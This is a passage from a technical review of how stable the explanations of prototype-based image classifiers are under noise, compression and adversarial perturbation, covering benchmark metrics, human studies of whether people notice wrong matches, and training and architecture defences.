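- for location, the number of grid cells, counted horizontally and vertically, between the old and new best matches, and the change in the wider area of high similarity;
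- for activation, the relative change in the prototype's score and in the similarities across its whole map;
- for rank, the number of places that the prototype moves up or down among all prototypes;
- for class, the change in the class totals and the number of places that the originally predicted class moves.

The two class measures can give different results. Suppose the totals for three species change from 8, 2 and 1 to 6, 3 and 1. Schlinge and colleagues divide the sum of the smaller values in each pair (6 + 2 + 1 = 9) by the sum of the larger values (8 + 3 + 1 = 12) and subtract the result from 1, which gives a change of 25 per cent. The predicted species is still first, so its rank change is 0.

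PIP-Net was the most robust model in both location and activation. This is expected, because all the models saw images with altered colours and geometry during training, but only PIP-Net was explicitly penalised for treating two altered views of an image differently. The result is therefore good evidence that such a penalty works against familiar kinds of change, and weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

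The ranking of PIP-Net's prototypes was less stable. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this to the top scores being very close together, because the model limits scores to between 0 and 1. If the three best prototypes score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, a change of 0.02 is enough to reorder them. A user could then see the same boxes in the same places, but with a different prototype listed as the main reason. The predicted class remained relatively stable.

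In ProtoPool, by contrast, the position of the best match moved more than the wider area of high similarity did. This fits the earlier example of a prototype with two nearly equal matches.

Pruning, which is meant to remove prototypes that match the background, slightly improved ProtoPNet's rank stability on birds and cars. Schlinge and colleagues infer that the deleted prototypes were more sensitive than the rest. But part of the gain could come from the shorter list, in which prototypes have fewer ranks to move between. Pruning removed about 5 per cent of the prototypes on birds and 9 per cent on cars. The class measures did not improve, so the pruned network's predictions were no more stable.

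ProtoPNet was more sensitive on NICO, a dataset of animals in varied surroundings, than on birds or cars. Schlinge and colleagues think this is because NICO is an easier task, which lets the network rely on simple features such as colour. Another possible reason is that the NICO test images already have unfamiliar colours, so a shift in hue or saturation could do more harm. Schlinge and colleagues divided the NICO images by colour so that the training and test backgrounds would differ, whereas they cropped the bird and car images to the object.

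Schlinge and colleagues present these results as charts and scale some of the measures by the largest value any model reached. The charts are useful for comparing the models, but a user cannot tell from them how often to expect a box to move.

### Continuity in ProtoScore

Part labels are not useful for a heartbeat recording. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoScore, a set of measures intended for images and other data but tested mainly on time series. It applies to models whose prototypes each represent a whole input, such as a typical recording, rather than part of one.

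Its measure of stability under noise is called continuity. Monke and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the data's average range. For each input, they find the nearest prototype before and after the noise and measure the distance between those two prototypes in the latent space. The distance is 0 if the prototype is the same. The score is

continuity = exp(−average distance),

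so it equals 1 if no input changes its nearest prototype, and falls towards 0 as the average distance grows.

On a dataset of electrocardiograms, with four prototypes per model, one prototype method scored between 0.97 and 1.00 and another between 0.83 and 1.00. Higher scores indicate more stability, but each score combines how often the prototype changes with how far apart the old and new prototypes are. If 5 per cent of inputs switch to a prototype at distance 2, the average distance is 0.1 and the score is 0.90. The score is the same if 20 per cent switch to a prototype at distance 0.5. The score also depends on the scale of the latent space. Doubling every distance in it would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.82 without changing any explanation.

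The lowest score, 0.83, corresponds to an average distance of 0.19. For the same model, Monke and colleagues report a contrastivity of 0.38, which they define as the average distance between prototypes. If the two formulas were applied as written, and the prototypes involved in a switch were typically this far apart, about half of the recordings changed their nearest prototype. The share would be different if the software rescales the distances. The percentage of inputs that keep their nearest prototype would be easier to interpret than the score.

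### Exact body parts in FunnyBirds

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) object in *Tell me why* to how the stability score locates body parts. CUB-200-2011 marks each part with a single point, so a box can cover half a wing and still miss the wing's point. They moved the test to FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with exact outlines for the beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings.

Turbé and colleagues also replaced the box. They count a prototype as present on a part if its match multiplied by its importance for the class exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside the part's outline. They then use the original formula to compare the results before and after noise. They tested four models, including ST-ProtoPNet (a later variant of ProtoPNet) and their own ProtoFM, which adds a small prototype classifier to a large pretrained vision model. In their evaluation, both scores run from 0 to 1.

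| Model | Stability | Consistency | Prototypes used per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.99 | 0.55 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.98 | 0.00 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.99 | 0.65 | 6 |

All four models are almost perfectly stable, so the test is nearly useless for choosing between them. It may have been too easy. Turbé and colleagues describe the perturbations as invisible, though they give no noise level, and the artificial images are simpler than real photographs. These scores are therefore compatible with the much lower ones for real birds.

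The threshold of 0.1 may also have raised ProtoViT's stability score. ProtoViT spreads its decision over 504 prototypes on average, so many of them could be too unimportant to reach the threshold on any part. Their lists would be empty both before and after the noise, and they would count as stable. This could explain how ProtoViT scores 0.98 for stability but 0.00 for consistency. Turbé and colleagues explain the 0.00 differently, saying that ProtoViT's prototypes often match different parts on different birds.

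Despite its perfect scores, PIP-Net scored zero on another FunnyBirds test, which checks whether an explanation identifies the parts that distinguish one class from another. Its prototypes stayed on the same parts, but those parts would not help a user understand why the bird belonged to one species rather than another.

### What can change while the score stays high

Huang and colleagues' stability score depends on where each prototype matches but not on how strongly. In the example of species A, the main reason for the decision moved from the head to the tail, but stability would still be 100 per cent as long as each prototype stayed on its own part.

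The score also includes photographs whose predicted class changed under the noise. Counting changes in which prototypes are cited only on photographs that keep their class would avoid both problems, as it would for JPEG compression. This method also needs no part labels, which Cars196 and NICO lack and few medical collections are likely to have.

Average stability, like the average location change, can hide a serious weakness. If a tenth of the prototypes move on every photograph and the rest never do, stability is still 90 per cent, but the explanations for a few species might be worthless. Reporting the score for each species, or for the worst tenth of the prototypes, would reveal this weakness.

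Repeating the noise also matters, because a score based on one noisy copy of each photograph is a poor guide to the worst copy a user could come across. If a match has a 10 per cent chance of moving each time someone adds fresh noise, it has an 88 per cent chance of moving at least once in 20 attempts.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for a chosen perturbation, even when the noise is much more visible. If a similarity depends equally on all n colour values and changes in proportion to them, random changes mostly cancel out, and noise of strength σ typically shifts the similarity in proportion to σ√n. An attacker who changes every value by ε in the most harmful direction shifts it in proportion to εn, which is (ε/σ)√n times as much. For ProtoPNet's 150,528 colour values, √n is 388. With ε at 8 levels, Hoffmann and colleagues' limit, and σ at 51 levels, the stronger reading of Huang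 and colleagues' noise, the attacker's edit would have about 60 times the effect.

A real backbone is not linear and does not weight all pixels equally, so the true ratio will differ. But a prototype match that persists under heavy random noise may still change under an adversarial perturbation too small to see.

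## Would a person notice that the explanation is wrong?

A disturbed explanation does less harm if its user can see that it is wrong. When a head prototype matches a bird's stomach, as in the Head on Stomach experiment, anyone can reject the match without knowing much about birds. But the user has to see enough of the photograph to recognise the stomach, because a tight crop of brown feathers could come from almost anywhere on the bird.

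Other disturbances produce explanations that look normal. If noise swaps a clay-coloured sparrow's head prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's, the user still sees two small brown heads side by side, and only a birdwatcher might object. A match that depends on hidden compression artefacts can look right even to a birdwatcher. In a medical scan, a layperson cannot judge whether the highlighted tissue resembles a stored lesion, so the explanation may look plausible even when the highlighted region has moved far. An attacker trying to mislead users would aim for matches like these. The Head on Stomach attack lets the attacker choose any target cells, including ones that cover a believable part.

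### Two tasks for 950 people

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) carried out the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with two methods that produce heat maps. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 50 to each of 19 studies. Most participants knew little about machine learning.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four different species and picked the one they thought was right. Kim and colleagues hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. After pilot studies, they also simplified ProtoPNet's display to show only the prototypes and the matching regions, and asked participants to rate how similar each pair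 looked.

| Result on bird photographs (%) | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 73.2 | 66.0 | 50 |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 53.6 | 62.8 | 50 |
| Right species chosen out of four | 54.5 | 33.8 | 25 |

Kim and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes or has just been told. A person who is told that two patches match will look for a likeness and usually find one. The ProtoPNet results support this, because participants leaned towards belief overall, accepting 63 per cent of the explanations if correct and wrong predictions count equally. The 53.6 per cent alone doesn't prove bias, since people who guessed would also believe about half of the wrong predictions.

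The explanations helped a little. If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time and its users judge as these participants did, 15 per cent of the predictions they accept would be wrong, compared with 20 per cent if they accepted everything. But 70 per cent of the predictions they reject would be correct.

In the distinction task, participants did better with heat maps than with prototypes. With heat maps from GradCAM, a common post hoc method, they chose the right species 71.2 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues tested prototypes only on correctly classified photographs in this task. They also tested heat maps on misclassified photographs, and participants' success fell to between 26 and 32 per cent, close to guessing.

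Participants still valued the explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

All these results concern wrong predictions. When noise changes the explanation but not the predicted species, the user can notice the problem only if the match itself looks wrong. Kim and colleagues did not show participants any perturbed photographs, so their results are indirect evidence about noise.

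### Do people and the network agree on similarity?

Kim and colleagues also compared participants' similarity ratings with the models' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, practically zero. For ProtoPNet, they report rank correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant, and conclude that human and model similarity differ.

The ProtoPNet result is weaker than it sounds. The published p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what these correlations would give with only ten data points, probably one for each of the ten prototypes in an explanation. With so few points, even a correlation of −0.6 would not be significant. Kim and colleagues interpret a negative correlation as agreement, presumably because the strongest match has rank 1. On that reading, the correlation of −0.52 suggests moderate agreement, but the test had too few data points to confirm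 it.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise other parts of the design. They argue that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently, and that ProtoPNet's rectangles can include parts of the bird that the prototype did not respond to. In their own study, they outlined the strongly activated area instead of drawing a rectangle, and asked simpler questions. They tested six part-prototype models on birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

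Davoodi and colleagues showed participants two matches at a time, each pairing a prototype with the region it had matched, and asked which pair was conceptually closer. Participants could also answer "both" or "none". They accepted 43.0 per cent of TesNet's matches, the highest share of any model, 40.4 per cent of ProtoPNet's, and 31.7 per cent of ProtoPool's, the lowest. These figures may be slightly too low, because a participant who found both matches acceptable might still have picked only the better one. But the researchers had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each decision, and the photographs were undisturbed.

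If so many undisturbed matches look wrong, a match that looks wrong is weak evidence of noise. Suppose noise has disturbed one match in ten, and 90 per cent of disturbed matches look wrong. If 60 per cent of undisturbed matches also look wrong, a match that looks wrong has only a 14 per cent chance of being disturbed. If only 5 per cent of undisturbed matches looked wrong, the chance would be 67 per cent. Better matches on clean photographs would therefore also make disturbances easier to notice.

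### Following the sum without understanding the match

Davoodi and colleagues' participants did much better at predicting the network's decision. They saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, each with a class number and a relative confidence, and guessed which class the network had chosen. For ProtoPNet, they were right 96.0 per cent of the time.

This result need not contradict the 54.5 per cent in Kim and colleagues' distinction task, because the two tasks test different things. Davoodi and colleagues' participants could count the class numbers and compare the confidences without looking at the birds. The researchers had also kept only photographs for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. The result shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, but not that they understand why a patch scored highly, which is the step that noise disturbs.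 With ProtoPool, where each prototype came with three possible classes, the share of correct guesses fell to 48.8 per cent.

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, which included a study with 15 users and ten everyday classes, such as toasters and snowmobiles. When users saw the prototypes for one class, they named it correctly 98 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and 55 per cent for ProtoTree. But only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's individual prototypes, and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's, got full marks for usefulness. A set of prototypes can therefore give a good overall impression even when many of them are poor, so a person may not notice one more bad match.

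They also show that a harmless edit can change what the user sees. When they cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes came from other species. When they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the three was a piece of background from another species' photograph. A user would probably spot the background, but might notice the wrong species only from the caption. This example covers only one bird, and ProtoTree's explanation did not change under the same edits.

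### A bird classifier with car prototypes

A prototype can help to classify a bird even if it looks nothing like one. When Baniecki and Biecek replaced ProtoViT's prototypes with the closest matches from photographs of cars, their best model still classified 85.7 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 87.2 per cent before. Its accuracy was about the same, at 85.6 per cent, when the replacements came from photographs of bird species missing from the dataset. Choosing the closest matches was important, because the same model reached only 74.5 per cent when they used car photographs in the normal projection stage.

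The classifier can work with headlights and car doors because it needs only scores that differ between species. If auklets' eyes reliably score higher against a certain headlight than other birds' eyes do, the headlight is useful evidence, even if it looks little like an eye to a person. Davoodi and colleagues saw the same thing without any manipulation, when a TesNet with one prototype per class reached about 88 per cent accuracy on their seven animal classes although its matches looked very unlike the prototypes.

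Some of the car matches could seem plausible. Baniecki and Biecek point to black wings paired with black car doors, a black head with a dark window, and orange feathers with orange paint. They warn that such readings are only a biased guess at what the network has learned, and that people find likenesses in the same way when the prototypes really are birds. These are their own readings of selected examples, and they did not test whether other viewers would accept the matches. Anyone who saw the full source photograph would notice the car, and Baniecki and Biecek say the swap is hard to discover mainly when the display shows only small patches.

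The experiment altered the model rather than the photographs, so it does not measure how easily noise changes a match. But it shows that a match can be untrustworthy even when the model is accurate, the similarity score is high and the viewer can see a likeness. A user whose photograph contains noise often has only these signs to judge by. An explanation disturbed by noise may also be harder to spot than one that shows a car, because an unaltered bird classifier can only show patches from photographs of birds.

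Baniecki and Biecek's planted triggers can also escape notice, because they can change a medical classifier's decision without showing in its explanation.

### Would an expert notice?

Radiologists can judge lesions that mean nothing to laypeople, such as online workers. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists scored ten of ProtoPNet's prototypes from breast scans, five benign and five malignant. They generally found the benign prototypes more clinically acceptable than the malignant ones. Two radiologists and ten prototypes are too few to show how often an expert would notice a bad match.

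Even experts tend to trust a system more when they agree with it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians judged skin lesions with help from a system that explained its diagnoses, though not with prototypes. Adding the explanations raised their trust by 17.5 per cent on average. Their mean trust score was 7.55 when they agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. Telling them that the system was uncertain made no difference (6.96 for uncertain diagnoses and 6.95 for confident ones). If noise changes the explanation but not the diagnosis, a clinician who already agrees with the diagnosis may have little reason to look closely at the explanation.

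A direct test would be fairly easy to run. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists first rated breast ultrasound images alone, then saw matched prototypes with their contribution scores and could revise their ratings. Researchers could repeat the second stage with some explanations computed from slightly noisy copies of the images that kept their predicted class. Comparing how often readers questioned these explanations and the clean ones would show whether people notice the difference.

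### Something to check

Defenders of prototypes can reply that a flawed explanation is still better than none. ProtoPNet shows the training patch and the region it matched, so a person can dispute the match, and a developer can look for prototypes that respond to the background. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) builds on this idea with a method that finds inconsistent prototypes and splits them into separate concepts. Its user studies had 54 participants and took them only six to ten minutes on average. Baniecki and Biecek partly agree with the defenders. They consider prototypes useful for questioning a network, but don't think they guarantee that it is right any more than an ordinary network would.

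For uses where security matters, Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering concept bottleneck models instead. These models first predict named features, such as "striped chest", and then predict the class from those features alone. They learn the features from labelled examples, so there is no projection stage in which someone could swap birds for cars. Baniecki and Biecek also expect that any shortcut the model learns would at least have a name, and that people could correct it more easily. Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they say that nobody has yet tested backdoors against these models. The names can also mislead people, as Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the learned concepts did not correspond to the real features they were named after.

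Noise could also make a concept bottleneck model miss a striped chest, but the user can check "no striped chest" against the photograph. They can't do the same with a similarity score of 4.2, because it doesn't describe anything definite.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether people make such checks. Across two studies, 705 participants either classified emails as genuine or fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. On emails that the model had misclassified, participants who saw its six concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only its answer. Over all emails, the figures were 83 and 81 per cent, and the difference was not significant. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that the concepts help when the task seems difficult, the concepts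 are easy to identify and people change the ones they think are wrong.

These checks depend on labels that take a lot of work to produce. Bogani and colleagues trained the concept detectors for their sparrow task on 28,470 labelled feature values, while ProtoPNet needs only the name of the species in each photograph.

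## Does training on perturbed images make the explanations stable?

Users often fail to notice a disturbed explanation, so researchers have tried to make the networks less sensitive by training them on disturbed images. Whether this stabilises the explanations depends largely on what the training penalises. Adversarial training, the best-known method, penalises only wrong classifications, whereas some newer methods penalise changes in the explanation.

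### Adversarial training and the class total

Adversarial training teaches a network on images that have been perturbed to do as much harm as possible. It adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over all training images x with correct class y, of

max loss(x + δ, y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε.

For each batch of images, an inner search looks for the perturbation δ that most raises the loss, the usual penalty for a wrong answer, while changing each colour value by at most ε. An outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With ten rounds of PGD in the inner search, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

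Hoffmann and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation, for the inner search, with a random starting point, a single step of 10/255 and a limit of 8/255.

ProtoPNet's similarity scores affect this loss only through the class totals. In the example of species A, the main reason moved from the head to the tail while both totals stayed the same. The loss would not have changed either, so training would have had nothing to correct. The inner search would not look for such a perturbation, because it seeks only those that raise the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues say it was not clear in advance whether the method would help, since Head on Stomach doesn't involve misclassification.

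This training could still help indirectly. Pixels influence the class only through the latent vectors, so a backbone can resist attacks on the class by making these vectors respond less to small pixel changes. That would also keep the prototypes' matches steadier.

| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy under an attack on the class | Success rate of Head on Stomach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
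| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

Training on perturbed images to defend the predicted class also protected the explanations. The attack's success rate fell by about two thirds with ResNet-18 and slightly more with ResNet-34. However, both networks lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on clean photographs and misclassified more than four in ten of them.

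Hoffmann and colleagues measured the success rate only on photographs that the network classified correctly, so combining the columns gives a fairer comparison of the two kinds of training. With ResNet-18, the share of all test photographs that the network classified correctly and whose five matches withstood the attack rose from about 0.4 to 37 per cent. With ResNet-34, it rose from about 6 to 43 per cent. That is a large gain for someone who expects attacks, but someone who expects only camera grain loses the same 20 points for an unknown benefit, because Hoffmann and colleagues did not test these networks with random noise.

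### Why the success rate is a lower bound

Because PGD can miss harmful perturbations, the success rates of 34.0 and 27.0 per cent are minimums. An attacker who tried more starting points, rounds or target cells and kept the best result would succeed at least as often.

This matters especially after adversarial training, which can make a network harder to attack by following gradients without making it much less sensitive. In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 52.75 per cent correctly under PGD with 20 rounds, but only 48.20 per cent under AutoAttack, a stronger, standard collection of attacks, with the same limit on the pixel changes.

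Those attacks targeted the predicted class. Hoffmann and colleagues used only PGD to attack the explanations, so the true vulnerability of their networks could be considerably higher than the published rates.

### Robust prototypes judged by accuracy

Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, attacked ProtoPNet before Head on Stomach did, but they were trying to change the predicted class. They traced the network's misclassifications of black-footed albatross photographs to bad matches. Some photographs matched the similar beak of another albatross species, one matched a wing to a beak prototype, and others matched prototypes that showed background such as water.

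They concluded that prototypes of different species lay too close together in the latent space, and that too many encoded background. Their own network computes an attention map that gives more weight to cells that help tell classes apart, and multiplies each prototype's similarities by these weights. Training pulls the high-attention cells towards prototypes of their own species and pushes them away from all others, so that an attacker has to move a latent vector further to change the class.

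On photographs of cars, with a VGG-16 backbone, PGD at 8/255 reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy from 84.5 per cent to zero. It reduced the accuracy of Nakka and Salzmann's network from 83.8 to 32.9 per cent, although that network had not seen any perturbed images in training. They also trained both networks adversarially on birds:

| Backbone | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
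| VGG-16 | ProtoPNet | 60.1 | 10.3 |
| VGG-16 | Nakka and Salzmann's | 63.0 | 28.6 |
| ResNet-34 | ProtoPNet | 57.9 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-34 | Nakka and Salzmann's | 57.6 | 19.9 |

The new design therefore helped a lot with one backbone and hardly at all with the other. Hoffmann and colleagues later found a clean accuracy within a point of this one for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, so the heavy loss of accuracy probably did not come from one unusual training run.

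The results without adversarial training need more caution because Nakka and Salzmann tested their own defence only with standard attacks. They cite earlier work in which attackers who knew a network's architecture easily defeated most defences other than adversarial training.

Their evidence about explanations comes from a single albatross photograph. Under attack, ProtoPNet's best matches were with prototypes of other species, while their network still matched the same prototypes, but with much lower scores. They suggested that unusually low scores might reveal an attack. But this check would probably miss Head on Stomach, which is designed to produce a high score in the wrong place.

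Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues (2025) also report their method's accuracy rather than examining its explanations. Each class has one prototype, which represents whole images and also serves as the class's weights in the last layer. They train the backbone on both clean and perturbed images but update the prototypes using only clean ones. A penalty discourages differences between the probabilities predicted for the clean and perturbed versions of an image. On CIFAR-10, they report 84.63 per cent accuracy on clean images and 49.18 per cent under AutoAttack, each about one point higher than with ordinary adversarial training.

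They also measured how tightly the latent vectors cluster around their class centres, which is some evidence of how stable the latent space is. In this model, accuracy under attack is also some evidence of how stable the ranking of the prototypes is. All the prototypes have the same length and the most similar one determines the class, so the top prototype cannot change unless the class does. However, protecting the class is enough to protect the explanation only because the explanation gives the user almost nothing else. It has no box, and no training patch is tied to the prototype.

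### Random JPEG compression

Hoffmann and colleagues tried a milder remedy for the JPEG problem. Each time a photograph came up in training, it had a 50 per cent chance of being compressed at quality 20, whatever its species. They then tested the model on the same two test sets as before, one with the photographs of half the species compressed and one with the original photographs.

| Backbone | Altered test set | Original test set | Gap | Gap when compression revealed the class |
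|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.70 | 76.32 | 1.6 | 35.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.58 | 77.70 | 1.1 | 36.0 |
| VGG-19 | 74.59 | 76.30 | 1.7 | 31.5 |

The gap between the test sets almost disappeared and reversed, so the networks now did slightly worse on compressed bird photographs, as one would expect when compression destroys detail. The remedy also had little effect on accuracy on the original photographs. Compared with normal training, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with ResNet-18, 1.9 points lower with ResNet-34 and almost the same with VGG-19.

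This time, Hoffmann and colleagues did examine the explanations, again plotting the highest similarity scores for the same three photographs with and without compression. The scores of the top prototypes were much less erratic than before, but the researchers say the problem was not completely resolved. They do not report how often the top prototype changed, so the evidence about explanations is again limited to a few plots.

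The high accuracy on the original test set suggests that they started from the ordinary photographs, not from the collection in which the images of half the species were already compressed. Random compression would not have repaired that collection, because 100 species would have appeared both with and without artefacts and the other 100 only with them. A sharp photograph would still have ruled out half of the species. Compressing every image, in training and in use, would work better, although images compressed twice may still carry traces of the first compression.

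### PIP-Net's paired views

When training images are randomly altered, a network is normally trained only to assign the same class to both versions of an image. Nauta also trains PIP-Net to find the same prototypes in both versions.

1. Make two views of a training image by altering it in two different ways.
2. Pass both through the backbone, which gives each cell of the grid a share for every prototype. The shares for a cell add up to 1.
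3. For each pair of corresponding cells, multiply the two shares of each prototype and add up the products.
4. Take the negative logarithm of this sum and average it over all cells. The result is the alignment loss.

Suppose there are only two prototypes. If a cell has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in one view and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other, the sum is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If the shares in the second view are instead 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.71. A cell with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 in both views still has a loss of 0.69, so training encourages each cell both to keep its shares stable and to match one prototype strongly.

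A network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every cell of every image to the same prototype. Nauta prevents this by adding a penalty for any prototype that appears nowhere in the batch. The penalty hardly depends on how often a prototype appears, because sky, for example, is naturally more common than a particular beak.

For the first 10 rounds through the training images, the network learns from these two penalties alone. It then trains for another 60 rounds with an added penalty for wrong classes. *OPAL* (2026), which presents a model trained in a single stage, criticises the two stages and two extra penalties as a burden.

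Nauta chose alterations that leave the two views looking similar to a person. In effect, the training encourages one half of Equivalence 1, that the network should treat patches as similar if they look alike to a person. But it does this directly only for the alterations it uses. Nauta took these from TrivialAugment, which picks an alteration and its strength at random. The standard list includes rotations, shifts, and changes of brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, but not random noise or JPEG compression, so stability under those two would have to carry over from the other alterations. Adversarial perturbations also leave an image looking the same, but a random choice among the listed alterations will practically never produce one.

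Nauta's main paper measures something close to consistency rather than stability. It calculates how often each prototype's ten best-matching patches contain the same labelled body part. On CUB-200-2011 test photographs, the average was 93 per cent for PIP-Net with a modern convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt, and 65 per cent with ResNet-50, compared with 46 per cent for ProtoPNet. Much of the improvement came from the backbone. These photographs had no added noise. Schlinge and colleagues later found that PIP-Net's matches were the steadiest of the models they disturbed.

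Turbé and colleagues use the same idea in ProtoFM. They train the model to match corresponding patches from two views of an image, which differ in colour and geometry, to the same prototype with high confidence. ProtoFM scored 0.99 for stability, but ST-ProtoPNet scored the same in that test, so the result doesn't show whether this training helps.

### Hiding everything outside the box

Sacha and colleagues designed their training to fix spatial misalignment, in which a match depends on pixels outside the box. They tested the two parts of the training separately and together.

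The first is an alignment loss, different from PIP-Net's loss of the same name. For each training photograph, the network picks a random prototype of the correct species and computes its activation map, s. It then hides every pixel outside the most strongly activated tenth of the photograph and computes a second map, s̄, from what remains. The loss is the distance between the two maps, ‖s − s̄‖, multiplied by a weight λ. The extra pass through the network increases training time by 40 per cent on average.

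Like Sacha and colleagues' definition of misalignment, this loss is stricter than it needs to be, because it compares the whole map. The easiest way to satisfy it may be to keep similarities low and uniform everywhere except at the match.

The other part, masking augmentation, adds almost nothing to the training time. It covers one to six random rectangles in half of the training images with noise or plain grey. Each side is 10 to 50 per cent of the image's width or height. The network has to classify these images without the covered regions, which encourages it to learn prototypes that depend less on context.

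The table shows the benchmark results on birds before and after Sacha and colleagues added the variant that they judged best for each model.

| Model | Training added | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change (places) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Both, λ = 10 | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 13.5 → 1.6 | 76.4 → 76.5 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
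| TesNet | Masking only | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.4 | 81.6 → 82.6 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | Both, λ = 10 | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 | 80.8 → 81.2 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | Both, λ = 1 | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 12.7 → 6.2 | 82.5 → 82.9 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

Unlike adversarial training, this method improved the explanations without lowering clean accuracy. The benchmark's attack differs from the masks used in training, so the networks did not simply learn to resist the test. ProtoPool's improvement in location, however, was small and no larger than the variation between training runs. Sacha and colleagues suggest that its similarity function, which subtracts a prototype's average similarity from its highest, already has some of the same effect. They also seem to have chosen the best variants by their results on the test photographs, which probably makes the method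 look slightly better than it is.

Results for ProtoPNet show how differently the two parts behave on birds and cars:

| Training of ProtoPNet | Birds: activation change | Birds: accuracy after the attack | Cars: activation change | Cars: accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7 | 68.2 | 28.4 | 78.1 |
| Masking only | 5.0 | 77.0 | 28.3 | 77.8 |
| Alignment loss only, λ = 10 | 2.9 | 66.5 | 1.7 | 78.5 |
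| Both, λ = 10 | 1.7 | 74.0 | 1.3 | 86.4 |

On birds, masking alone removed most of the activation change and gave the best accuracy under attack. It had no effect on cars, although it helped TesNet on the same photographs. The alignment loss alone made the score of the top match far steadier on both datasets but did little or nothing to improve accuracy under attack. A designer who wants stable matches and stable predictions would have to use both methods and test them on the actual data.

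Sacha and colleagues measured the explanations properly, but only against changes outside the box. Their training gives no particular protection against noise inside it, and the Head on Stomach attack can alter the patches whose similarities it is designed to change. It is an open question whether a network trained this way would resist that attack.

### Training against the worst change of explanation

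None of these methods trains a network to keep its explanations stable under the worst perturbation. Adversarial training searches for that perturbation but compares only classes. PIP-Net and the alignment loss do compare explanations, but they use random alterations or masks. A designer could use PGD to find the perturbation that most changes a prototype's activation map, then train the network to keep the map the same. Huang and colleagues already generate perturbations aimed at activation maps, but only to test networks.

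Such training would need at least one extra gradient computation for every update, and several if the search took more rounds. It might also lower accuracy, as Hoffmann and colleagues' adversarial training did, because a network trained to ignore small changes may also ignore the faint differences between two sparrow species. Designers would also have to test the network with attacks not used in training, since resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to others.

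## Which changes of architecture keep prototypes on the same part?

Several designers have changed the network instead of showing it perturbed images. A head prototype can move to the belly because the cells for the head and belly may have nearly the same latent vector, prototypes of other species may have distorted the match during training, the similarity formula may magnify small shifts, or the cell may draw on pixels from across the photograph. Most new designs address one or two of these causes.

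### Copying the layout of the early layers

The early layers of a backbone preserve spatial information well because each of their cells responds mainly to a small area of the image. Huang and colleagues observed that the last layer loses much of this information. If a belly cell and a head cell end up with similar vectors, a prototype can match either, and a little noise may change which one it matches.

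One remedy, shallow-deep feature alignment, trains the last layer to reproduce the early layer's pattern of similarities between places in the image, such as the cells of a 7 by 7 grid.

1. Divide the early feature map into 49 patches, one for each cell of the last layer.
2. In each of the two maps, compute the cosine similarity t between every pair of places i and j.
3. Penalise the last layer wherever its similarity for a pair differs too much from the early layer's.

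The penalty is

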